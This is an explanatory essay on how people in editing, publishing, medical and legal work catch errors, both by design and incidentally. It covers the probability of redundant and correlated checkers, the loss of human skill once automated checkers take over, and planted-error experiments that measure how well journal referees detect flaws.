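# Human review steps that served as unplanned error checks in knowledge work

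## What counts as an error check in a chain of knowledge work

Several people usually handle a news story, a scientific paper, a medical record or a piece of legal evidence before anyone relies on it. One person writes it, another types or edits it, and someone else files it or sends it on. This series of steps is a *knowledge pipeline*, and the people between the producer and the user are *intermediaries*. Some intermediaries have the job of finding mistakes. Others find mistakes while doing a different job, such as typing the text or fitting it to a page, because they have to look at it closely.

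A *designed check* is a step whose stated purpose is to find errors, while an *incidental check* is a step that finds errors although its stated purpose is something else. An employer that shortens a pipeline or gives part of it to software will normally make sure the new process still serves each step's stated purpose, but may lose the incidental checks. Following four kinds of document through their traditional steps helps show where errors could be found.

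### A newspaper story

Sexsmith's *Copy editors* reports that at least six people saw a story before publication at The Globe and Mail in Toronto in 1972. The reporter's text went to a news editor and then to a traffic handler, who looked it over and assigned it to one of about fifteen copy editors. The copy editor checked clarity, grammar, spelling and facts. A copy chief then looked it over quickly, and the senior news editor read it a last time in proof, the trial print of the page.

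John Russial, a journalism professor writing for Poynter (2017), describes how newsrooms divide the work. Reporters get the story, find the sources and write, so a reporter is often the only person in the chain who can notice that a quotation differs from what the source said. The desk editor (or assigning editor) works on focus, completeness and organisation, and can notice that one side of a dispute is missing. Copy editors check mechanics, style and accuracy, look again at fairness and libel, and write the headline. They are the most likely to spot a misspelt name, or a date near the top that contradicts one near the end. Whoever reads the proof can catch errors that are visible only on the finished page, such as a headline over the wrong story.

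In *As copy desks vanish, ‘the stakes are higher’ for newsrooms*, Vento describes the copy editor as the first true reader of a story. A former New York Times copy chief told Vento that the copy editor was the "disinterested party" in the process. But a step that removes errors can also add them. A former Chicago Tribune copy editor recalled reworking a baseball headline until it fit a single column. It ran with a mistake even though one colleague had looked at it first.

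### A scientific paper

Co-authors are the first check on a paper. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) expects every author to approve the final version and answer for its accuracy. In *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the ICMJE also says that authors should have confidence in the integrity of their co-authors' contributions, which is a weaker demand than checking them. Yet co-authors are best able to notice a mislabelled sample or a wrong group size, because nobody later in the chain has the laboratory notebook.

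The handling editor decides whether the paper suits the journal and deserves review. Jakubisin and Inman, who work at two scientific journals, say this editor considers scope, impact, novelty and clarity. An editor may notice that a claim is far too large for the study behind it, and has more power than anyone else to act on that suspicion, because a journal editor can reject a paper even after accepting it.

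Referees are outside experts who assess the manuscript. The ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* states that peer review helps editors choose among manuscripts and often improves the reporting, though many readers take it to be a test of correctness. In practice, referees examine methods and interpretation closely, so they can catch a study design that cannot answer the question or a conclusion that the data do not support. They usually cannot see whether someone copied a number wrongly from an instrument.

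Copy-editors work on accepted papers. The European Association of Science Editors' *Science Editors' Handbook* (2013) describes their core job as making papers conform to the journal's style, format and language. Its checklists also cover whether the columns of a table add up, whether the percentages are right and whether the figures show what the text claims. According to Rising Scholars, an advice site for researchers, a mismatch between table and text is a normal reason to write to the author. Copy-editors also compare the citations in the text with the reference list, but few if any journals routinely verify that the original source has been cited correctly, so a tidy reference with wrong contents can get through every step.

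### An official or medical record

A doctor who dictates a report, or an official who drafts one, knows the case first-hand. A typist then turns the dictation or draft into a document. *Word Processors and Typists*, in the US government's occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists the typist's checking duties as spelling, grammar, punctuation and format. Medical transcriptionists, who type up doctors' recordings, check more than this. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists*, their duties include identifying inconsistencies, errors and missing information that could compromise a patient's care. They return the report to the physician for review and signature, so the author gets a second look at it.

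According to O*NET OnLine, file clerks read incoming material to determine where it belongs, and inspect files for correct placement, legibility and condition. Of their listed tasks, only reviewing invoices concerns whether the contents are right. But a clerk with the folder open sees the new page beside the old ones, which few other people do, and so is well placed to notice two different birth dates or a letter about somebody else.

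The later user may be a nurse, another doctor or a caseworker, who reads the record to act on it and can compare it with the patient or client in person. By then the author may have moved on or forgotten the case, which makes a doubtful entry hard to resolve.

### A document in a lawsuit

In US civil cases, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, a stage called discovery. *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes how a large law firm did this on paper. The firm collected documents from the client's files, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and numbered every page. The people collecting them might notice that a box was missing. Junior attorneys then quickly sorted the documents into those the firm had to hand over and those it did not. Their official task was to judge relevance, but they were also the first outsiders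 to read the client's papers and could notice an altered date or a missing attachment.

Clerical staff then built an index, recording each document's type, date, sender and recipient. They had to work out where each document began and ended in a box of loose pages, because the paper clips were not a reliable guide. If an agreement was written one day, signed on another and faxed on a third, they had to decide which date a lawyer would search for. People doing this kind of work notice missing pages and impossible dates.

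Lawyers also conduct a privilege review to withhold confidential communications between lawyer and client. It is a designed check against disclosing them by accident, but the second reading can also expose wrong decisions from the first. Production, when the documents are handed to the other side, is the last chance to notice gaps in the numbering. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an attorney must sign each disclosure and each response to a request, based on "a reasonable inquiry".

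### Stated purpose and actual effect

*Manifest and Latent Functions* (Merton, 1957) is a standard sociological treatment of how a practice can be useful in ways nobody planned. Merton distinguishes a practice's intended benefits to a group (manifest functions) from benefits that are "unintended and unrecognized" (latent functions). His example is the Hopi rain ceremony, which does not produce rain but brings scattered members of the group together and may strengthen their sense of belonging. An observer who considers only whether the ceremony produces rain will conclude that it is useless.

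Finding errors is the manifest function of a designed check, in Merton's terms. An incidental check only loosely resembles his latent functions, which are unrecognised as well as unintended. Copy editors, for example, know that they catch factual mistakes. The journal Radiology created the post of scientific editor in 2017 to relieve its deputy editors of language work and improve the reporting, and its staff say they hope the early close reading will also prevent some published corrections. A step counts here as an incidental check for errors outside its stated purpose, whether or not anyone knows that it catches them. The same step can therefore be a designed check for some errors and an incidental check for others, as when a typist who is checking spelling notices a wrong dose.

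Merton also insisted that motive and function vary independently. A designed check may find nothing, and the label does not show how well a step works.

### Three conditions, and some hard cases

A step works as an error check only if the person doing it reads the content, knows enough to see that something is wrong, and can return the work or stop it. These conditions seem necessary, but they are not sufficient, because a tired reader can miss an obvious mistake and a junior one can notice it and say nothing.

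Whether a person knows enough to catch an error depends on the error. A clerk who retypes a report without understanding it sees every word and may well catch errors of form, but will miss a tenfold overdose that is spelled correctly. O*NET OnLine's *Medical Transcriptionists* lists tasks that include telling homonyms apart, recognising mistakes in medical terms and checking with doctors to get the correct information. Those workers meet all three conditions for many errors that an ordinary typist would copy faithfully. A typist with partial knowledge may also "correct" a right word into a wrong one. Science copy-editors work under the principle that they should find good authority for any change.

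An editor who sees an error but has no time to query it is a harder case. Beverley Spencer, a copy editor at the Globe from 2002 to 2009, told Sexsmith that merging the copy desk with the layout desk left less and less time to ask reporters what a sentence meant. Copy editors still caught "the big stuff" and tidied the grammar, and they were still formally allowed to query anything. Reviewers therefore need the time to return work as well as the authority. A shortage of time affects ambiguous claims more than spelling mistakes, because an editor can correct spelling without the reporter's help.

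A manager who signs work without reading it has as much power as anyone to stop it, but has not checked it. A *sign-off* is a named person's formal approval, for which that person must answer. It may still help if the prospect of blame makes people more careful at earlier steps, but any reading then happens at those steps. A sensible sign-off does not always require the signer to read everything. Rule 26, for example, demands a reasonable inquiry, which a lawyer can partly delegate. However, EDRM's *Fed.R.Civ.P. 26(g) Was Violated by Permitting Client Searches With Minimal Oversight* reports that one court found a violation where counsel had let clients run their own searches with little supervision.

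### Detection and interception

Steps can be compared using a few simple measures. Suppose 200 records reach a transcriptionist and 20 of them contain an error. The transcriptionist flags 12 records, of which 9 are really wrong. The *detection rate*, the share of the errors reaching a step that the step finds, is 9 out of 20, or 45%. The other 3 flags are *false alarms*, correct work flagged as wrong. If the doctor then corrects 6 of the 9 errors before a nurse acts on the records, only those 6 count as *interceptions*, errors found and corrected before they reach the person they could harm. The interception rate is 6 out of 20, or 30%.

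A detection rate means little without the number of false alarms. A transcriptionist who flagged all 200 records would detect every error, but the doctor would soon stop answering. The gap between 45% and 30% represents errors that people noticed but that went through anyway, as happened with the overworked editor. Detection rates are also hard to measure in ordinary work, because the office can count the 12 flags but doesn't know that there were 20 errors.

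### Why job descriptions and budgets leave incidental checks out

Employers write job descriptions around the output they want, such as typed pages and coded records. A manager buying software to do the typing will ask whether it types quickly and accurately. Merton similarly complained that practical men of affairs set the questions for researchers who study only manifest functions.

Successful checking also leaves little trace. When a copy editor's question leads a reporter to correct a figure, the printed story shows no sign of the error. People do count the corrections and complaints that follow when errors get through. Star and Strauss (1999), in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice*, argue that people see work only through the indicators they have chosen for it. Clerical work is commonly measured in pages per hour, which leaves out the good questions a clerk asks.

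The judgment in this work is harder to see from a distance. A senior attorney at the law firm said that ideally "you hire chimpanzees" to do the indexing. Blomberg and colleagues never came across the indexing during their time with the attorneys, but found a good deal of judgment in it when they went to look. Senior management was considering sending the documents to the Philippines for coding, with the quality of the data "guaranteed", although the firm's technology director did not explain how. Such a guarantee can cover the fields in a database, but it is hard to see how it would cover a coder's remark that a page seems to be missing, since nobody had asked for such remarks.

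Making an error check part of someone's job gives it only limited protection. Medical transcriptionists' official duties include finding errors, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their employment will fall 4% between 2025 and 2035 because speech recognition lets physicians document a visit as it happens. When only the physician checks the software's draft, a second person no longer listens for errors.

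None of this proves that incidental checks are worth their cost. The people who vouch for them often have jobs at stake, as the New York Times copy editors did in 2017 when they protested that management regarded much of their work as "low-value editing". The law firm's indexing staff were under similar pressure and defended their jobs by cutting a step. One worker had recorded each document's details on a form, and a colleague had keyed the form into the database. The staff began coding straight into the database, which was cheaper but removed the colleague's step. Nobody seems to have asked whether those colleagues had been catching mistakes.

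## When a second reader removes errors: the theory

The law firm's staff who used to key the indexing forms into a database may have caught many mistakes or none. Even with a full record of their catches, we could not tell how much their step was worth, because someone else might have found the same mistakes later. A reader's value depends on what everyone else in the pipeline misses, and we can use basic probability to work out how much another reader can add.

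### Multiplying the miss rates

Suppose that a document contains 100 errors and goes through three readers in turn, each of whom finds and corrects 30% of the errors that reach them. The first reader corrects 30 errors and leaves 70. The next corrects 30% of those 70, or 21, and leaves 49. The last corrects about 15 and leaves 34. In general, a reader with detection rate d misses a share 1 − d of the errors, and the share that survives n readers is the product of their miss rates:

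share surviving = (1 − d₁) × (1 − d₂) × … × (1 − dₙ)

Here that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, or about 34%. In this calculation, an error counts as found only if the reader also gets it corrected.

Three rather poor readers can therefore remove two-thirds of the errors between them. By the same formula, dropping the third reader leaves 49 errors instead of 34, which is 43% more. The increase would still be 43% if the other two readers were excellent, but far fewer errors would be involved.

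All of this assumes that the readers' misses are independent, meaning that the next reader is as likely to catch an error the last one missed as any other error. Real errors differ in how hard they are to see. Suppose that half of all errors are invisible to everyone, and that each reader finds 60% of the rest. Each reader still finds 30% of the errors in an unreviewed document on average, so testing readers one at a time would not distinguish this case from the independent one. But the share of errors that survives all three readers is now 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³, or 53%, and adding more readers cannot bring it below 50%.

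| Number of readers | Errors surviving if misses are independent | Errors surviving if half are invisible to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 58% |
| 3 | 34% | 53% |
| 5 | 17% | 51% |
| 10 | 3% | 50% |

*Correlated misses* are the tendency of two checkers to overlook the same errors, which makes the second less useful than their detection rate suggests. Let m be the probability that a reader misses a given error, and suppose that m varies from error to error in the same way for both readers. The share of errors that both miss is then the square of the average m plus the variance of m, and the variance is the loss due to correlation. In the example, the share is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A second reader of the same kind therefore adds less when the errors differ more in difficulty.

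All three readers in the example are equally able, but the second finds only 17% of the errors that arrive and the third only 8%. A manager could easily mistake this for laziness in the later readers, but would be right that the third step does little. Dropping it would let through 9% more errors, rather than 43%.

Blind spots can also help if they differ between readers. Suppose that half the errors in a document are in the wording and half are in the figures. One reader finds 60% of the wording errors and none in the figures, while a colleague does the reverse. Each finds 30% of all the errors, and together they miss 40%, whereas two independent readers who each find 30% would miss 49%. This seems to be the best theoretical argument for a process in which people handle the same document for different reasons.

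### Why checkers miss the same things

Engineers face this problem when they fit backup parts and want to multiply the failure rates. If a part has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, two such parts have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing, provided their failures are independent. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) examined how well this reasoning holds in aviation and spaceflight. In 1996 the guidance computer of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. An identical backup took over, reached the same result and shut down a few milliseconds later. In another case, all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner had the same fault because the same maintenance staff had refitted their oil lines without the rings that prevent leaks.

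Two copy editors with the same stylebook and training are in some ways like the two computers. They also work from the same text, so neither can tell when a source never said the quoted words. Calling the source would help with that error, but adding a third editor would not.

Aviation has two remedies with counterparts in office work. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must have different people do the same maintenance job on the two engines. Engineers also build backups that use different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. A file clerk who sees a new page beside the old ones, or a nurse who compares a record with the patient, also has a different input.

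Variety has limits, however. Downer reports that in experiments, backups with different designs work better than identical ones, but not as well as fully independent ones would. Designers with similar professional backgrounds tend to arrive at similar solutions, and the same storm can strain even very different machines. People trained in the same profession presumably converge too, and AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes. To find out how independent two checkers are, someone has to give both the same errors and count how many they both miss.

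### Landau's case for duplication

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau attacked the traditional view among office managers that having two people do the same work is wasteful. He began with an airliner that landed safely with a damaged rudder. The pilot could compensate with other features of the aircraft, which was reliable because it was "a very redundant system". He thought public agencies should be redundant too.

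The theory came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on a blog about military procurement, quotes Landau's conclusion that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts, and that the probability of failure falls exponentially as an organisation adds redundancy. High reliability might therefore require only modest redundancy. The product rule also predicts an exponential fall, since each extra independent reader removes a constant fraction of the remaining errors.

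Landau criticised administrators whose ideal is an organisation with no overlap and units that all work perfectly. Such an organisation has to be perfect, because any failure stops it. If a process has 100 steps that must all succeed and each works 99% of the time, the whole process works only 37% of the time.

Landau also made a subtler argument, which matters more for knowledge work. Landau wrote that in an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts", "error could not be detected" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly*, 2021). When one clerk adds up a column, nobody can tell from the total alone whether it is right, but if a second clerk gets a different total, at least one of them has made a mistake. Landau wanted agencies to run rival plans at the same time but separately, so that each would serve as a control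 for the others. This requires independence, because a second clerk who copies the first clerk's total provides no check on it.

Von Neumann's scheme has machines vote on the answer, whereas in an office pipeline a single copy editor can hold a story. If three independent readers each find 30% of errors and any one of them can have an error corrected, they find 66% between them. If correction needed two votes out of three, they would catch only 22%, fewer than one reader working alone. But voting reduces false alarms. If each reader wrongly objects to 5% of correct statements, at least one of the three will object to 14% of them, while a majority will object to fewer than 1%. Giving every intermediary the power to stop the work therefore catches more errors but also creates more queries to answer.

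### Sagan's reply: extra checkers change the others

A vacuum tube fails at the same rate whether or not it has a backup, but people usually know when they have one. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the danger.

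One of Sagan's reasons was social shirking: people do less when they believe that others will take up the slack. A reader working alone might find 60% of errors and leave 40%. If the employer adds a second reader and each then finds only 35%, together they leave 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, slightly more than the single reader left. The second reader stops being useful when each reader's detection rate falls to about 37%, a loss of well over a third of their effectiveness.

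Shirking may never be that strong. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan in the same issue of the journal. Sagan had illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and had subtracted 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness for each guard added. By the product rule, two such guards are 84% effective as a team, four are 76% effective, five are 56% effective and six are useless. Bunn changed only the form of the loss, multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each guard added. The team's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and declines slowly after that. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there for any plausible number of guards.

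Bunn found the multiplicative version more plausible, since many facilities use large guard forces and presumably would not if guards became useless once there were six of them. But Bunn acknowledged that no public data established the size of the effect, and extra guards could even have the opposite effect. Some American guards had told interviewers that they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned. More colleagues might have persuaded them to stay. Similarly, a lone copy editor with more stories than they can handle may read more carefully once someone else takes half.

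Sagan's second reason was what engineers call a common-mode error, a fault in one component that brings down the whole system. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary, very unreliable aircraft. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on one engine. With two engines the chance of disaster is about 2.8%, and with four it is about 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the chance of an explosion by more than they lower the chance that every engine fails.

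Readers also introduce errors. A Chicago Tribune editor, for example, reworked a headline until it was wrong. If every reader corrects 30% of the errors in a document and adds two new ones, the total approaches about seven as more people read it, so a document that starts with five errors will get worse.

Sagan's third reason was overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risks. A reporter who trusts the copy desk, for example, may check fewer names. A reader who finds 30% of errors provides no net benefit if the writer responds by making 43% more of them. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three mechanisms for a guard force. Common-mode errors made the system backfire. Shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse, while overcompensation did not cause a backfire by itself. The simulation is built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it tests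 whether they lead to the results he predicted, not how real guards behave.

It isn't obvious how these arguments apply to incidental checks. A typist has to look at every word to type it, whether or not an editor will read the page afterwards, so the typist's attention doesn't depend on feeling responsible for errors. That might make incidental checks more resistant to shirking than designed ones. But a typist who notices something odd can easily decide that raising it is the editor's job, in which case shirking would reduce how many errors people report, not how many they notice.

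### Bainbridge on the person who is left to watch

When software takes over a step, the employer usually keeps someone to supervise it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that person may be unable to do the job. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automate normal operation and leave the operator to watch for faults and take over when they occur.

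Taking over from an automatic process requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching the process may therefore have become an inexperienced one, but has to take over when it is already misbehaving and needs more skill than usual. Operators can easily recall how the process behaves only if they use that knowledge often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. An employer could thus automate a step, see no decline for years, and notice the loss of skill only when the last people who had done it by hand retired.

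The operator also loses track of the current state of the work. Manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Somebody who steps in suddenly lacks that knowledge. This problem is milder for documents, since an editor can usually delay a story for an hour, whereas a chemical reaction continues while the operator catches up. But a reviewer who took no part in producing a report still has to reconstruct what its author knew.

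Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants traditionally dealt with this by making operators write down the readings, but as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Likewise, a typist who handles every word of a document can notice its errors but won't necessarily do so.

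Bainbridge's deepest objection is that an employer installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, and then asks a person to judge whether its decisions are right. If the computer is faster and considers more factors, the supervisor has no better answer to compare its results with and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The supervisor may recognise an absurd result, but cannot distinguish a plausible wrong one from a right one.

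Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on simulators. Neither is a complete answer, since nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training because their operators so rarely intervene, but managers will find that spending hardest to justify when a system hardly ever fails.

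### Why a better checker can leave weaker people

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, September 2026) presents an economic model of that last problem. In the model, an organisation's staff review work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working, and the organisation decides how much human skill to maintain. It knows that skill fades and that the checker can fail, and it bears the full cost of every missed error, so the result does not depend on managers being foolish or selfish.

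Detection in the model depends on the total evidence available. There is a small amount that anyone would have without special training, plus whatever human skill and the checker contribute. If these sources are independent and reviewers wrongly reject 5% of correct work, then

detection rate = Φ(√(0.25 + K + G) − 1.645)

where K is human skill, G is the checker's contribution, and Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal curve. The square root is a standard measure of how far apart correct and faulty work appear to the reviewer. The number 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%.

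The argument depends on how much one more unit of skill improves detection. For barely trained staff (K of about 0.5), an extra unit raises detection from 53% to 64% with a weak checker (G = 2.25), but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with a strong one (G = 16), because hardly any errors are left to find. Maintaining skill takes the same time and effort in both cases. People must either train or do some of the work themselves, which is slower than leaving it to the machine. An organisation with a strong checker therefore sensibly maintains less skill. The skill would still be valuable during a breakdown, but breakdowns are too rare to make up the difference.

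Gan and Gan calculated the best policy for three checkers, let each one work without interruption for a long time, and then switched it off:

| Checker | Routine work kept for human practice | Detection while it works | Detection when it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middling | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
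| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Replacing the weak checker with the strong one cuts the share of errors missed from 13.2% to 0.7% on a normal day. On the day the checker fails, the staff miss 78.5% of errors instead of 25%. That is little better than the 87.4% that people with no task-specific training would miss. The organisation starts retraining at once, and most of the gap closes within ten periods.

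These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration. They assume that skill declines by 15% a period, that the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, and that once it fails it tends to stay down. Other values would change the percentages but are less likely to change the direction of the result. That direction depends on the assumption that a better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working, which is false if skilled people can get the most out of a good tool.

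Several other assumptions favour the organisation. In the model, the evidence from people and the checker is independent, so they have no shared tendency to miss the same errors. Errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the checker is working, and nobody times them to coincide with a breakdown. Everyone also knows when the checker has failed. If it failed unnoticed, there would be no retraining, and nobody would know to look harder. Gan and Gan also leave out *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong output or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. This bias would presumably make detection lower than in the table even while the checker was working, because reviewers would not fully use their own judgment.

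In the model, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors averaged over working and broken periods, and the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%. During breakdowns, the organisation with the strong checker misses more, at 41.3% against 23.0%. An employer who cares only about the total should buy the strong checker and accept more missed errors during breakdowns. An employer for whom a breakdown could be disastrous should require staff to be able to find a minimum share of errors unaided. Setting that minimum at half adds about 15% to the cost with the strong checker and nothing with the weak or middling one.

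A less demanding precaution is to accept more false alarms during a breakdown. If reviewers as skilled as the strong checker reject 20% of correct work instead of 5%, they find 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%. Planning to retrain reviewers when trouble comes is of limited use, because skill keeps fading until the training takes effect. If skill fades by 10% a period and new training takes four periods to have any effect, an organisation must start with 37% more skill than it needs to have enough throughout.

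Evidence that unaided skill declines is still thin, although doctors' unaided detection rates fell after some clinics introduced AI into colonoscopy. For incidental checks, the model may be too optimistic about employers. In the model, the organisation knows exactly how many errors human skill prevents. An organisation that has never counted the errors its typists catch will place no value on this checking, and will invest less than the model predicts. Gan and Gan's closest case is an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors. With the middling checker, its staff find 23% of errors when the checker fails, rather than 50%.

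### When output grows and reviewing hours do not

Software that drafts text can weaken a review step even when the reviewer's skill and hours stay the same. Suppose a team produces 100 reports a week with one error in each, and a reviewer with just enough time to read them all finds 60 errors and misses 40. The team then starts using AI and produces 200 reports a week, still with one error in each. If the reviewer reads half of them properly and leaves the rest unread, the reviewer still finds 60 errors, but 140 get through. The team produces twice as many reports, and 3.5 times as many errors survive review.

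Reading all 200 reports at twice the speed may be slightly better. If each minute of reading removes the same fraction of the remaining errors, halving the time raises the miss rate from 40% to 63% (the square root of 0.4), and 126 errors get through. This assumption favors fast reading, because a reader who goes too fast stops following the argument and can find only misspellings.

Even if the AI drafts more accurately and halves the number of errors per report, more errors get through than before. The 200 reports contain 100 errors, the same as the original total, but a reviewer who reads half of the reports finds only 30 errors, so 70 get through instead of 40. To keep the number at 40, the AI would have to cut errors per report by about 71%. The reviewer could catch more errors by choosing which reports to read, if there were some way to tell which were likely to be wrong.

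Adding reviewers solves the problem only if every role grows. Gan and Gan compiled figures for the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, where submissions rose from 7,262 for 2024 to 11,603 for 2025. The number of listed referees more than doubled in the same year, when the conference introduced a reciprocal-reviewing requirement. The requirement did not cover area chairs, who weigh the referees' reports and help to reach decisions. Their number rose by only 32%, and submissions per chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. A conference can therefore have plenty of referees but too few people with time to notice that two reports contradict each other. The referee and chair figures are counts of listed names, so they do not measure how carefully anyone read.

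## Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can measure how carefully people read a document by planting errors in it and counting how many the reviewers report. Because they know how many errors they planted, they can calculate a true detection rate, which ordinary office records do not provide. Sending out a copy without planted errors also gives an estimate of false alarms, but real documents have mistakes of their own, so somebody has to judge whether each objection is justified.

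The best-known experiments of this kind tested the referees of medical journals, and many recent ones test language models that do a referee's job. Refereeing is meant to catch errors, so a typist or a clerk would not necessarily do as well on the same errors.

### Medical referees

Godlee and colleagues (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper already accepted by the BMJ, a general medical journal, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. *Peer review* (1997), an editorial by Smith, the BMJ's editor at the time, reports that nobody found more than five and 16% found none.

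The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they cannot see the authors' names or when they have to sign their reports. Neither change significantly affected the number of weaknesses they found, and the group averages ranged from 1.7 to 2.1. This is some evidence that a sign-off alone does not make people read better, although referees face few consequences for missing an error.

In the same year, William Baxt and colleagues published a similar test of referees for an emergency-medicine journal, using a manuscript with ten major errors. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of automated research that also covers human peer review, the 203 referees found about a third of the errors. About 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions, an error that referees should be well placed to catch.

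Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed a larger experiment with 607 BMJ reviewers. Each reviewer was due to receive the same three reports of randomised trials over several months. The experimenters had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each report. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first report, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%.

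The error reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection pointed it out, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. Referees of medical trials presumably know to check the randomisation, but nothing prompts them to look twice at a plausible introduction.

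The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions another experiment with a known number of errors, in which 260 readers of a clinical trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies, finding about two each.

| Experiment | People who took part | Errors present | Average found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about 3 |
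| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 522 | 9 | 2.6 |
| Trial report with discrepancies | 260 | 39 | about 2 |

The average hardly changes as the number of errors rises from 8 to 39. The papers and readers were different, but it looks as if people tend to report two or three problems and then stop. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, did this deliberately when she refereed the BMJ's eight-error paper, unaware that it was an experiment. In a letter to Times Higher Education, she recalled telling the editors that the paper had fatal flaws, listing three, and offering to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, which they never requested.

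If many referees stop once they have found enough to reject a paper, the detection rates understate what they could find. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, the first report on the three-paper experiment, acknowledged that some reviewers may have done this. Even among reviewers with no training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, which was the right verdict. But stopping early can't explain all the missed errors, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended it. When a referee stops after listing three flaws, the researchers can correct those three and send the rejected paper to another journal with the rest still in it.

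### A panel of three

Journals usually send a paper to more than one referee. If each of three referees finds 29% of the major errors and their misses are independent, the survival formula gives 0.71³, so about 36% of those errors would get past all three. Together the referees would find nearly two-thirds.

That figure overstates how well the panel would do, mainly because some errors are much easier to find than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of referees would find each of three errors and only 13% would find each of the other six. The average referee would still find 2.58 of the nine errors, but three referees together would miss 46% of them instead of 36%. The true share missed depends on how difficult each error was to find, but the results for biased randomisation suggest that the differences were large.

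The referees in the experiment were also probably better than average. Fewer than half of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues considered were eligible and agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67). Even when a referee finds an error, it may not get corrected, because the editor has to take the comment seriously and the author has to act on it.

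The number of errors caught also depends on which referees a paper happens to get. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If all referees had been equally likely to find any given error, the standard deviation would have been no more than about 1.4. Referees therefore differ in skill or effort, and some papers will get three weak ones.

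### Training referees

The BMJ experiment was designed to test reviewer training. One group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial, a second group received the same material by post, with exercises and a CD-ROM, and a control group received nothing. On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found on average 2.96 of the nine major errors, the postal group 3.14 and the control group 2.13. On the third paper, the gap was smaller, at 3.18 and 3.37 against 2.71, and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for baseline differences between the groups.

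Schroter and colleagues concluded that short training has only a slight impact. That may slightly understate the result for the second paper. By the survival formula, raising each referee's detection rate from 24% to 34% would cut the share of errors that get past three referees from 44% to 29%. But there is no good evidence that the benefit lasts, and a journal would have to keep retraining people who are mostly unpaid. The reviewers' own opinions were no guide to whether the training had worked. After the workshop, 81% of those who gave an opinion expected their reviews to improve.

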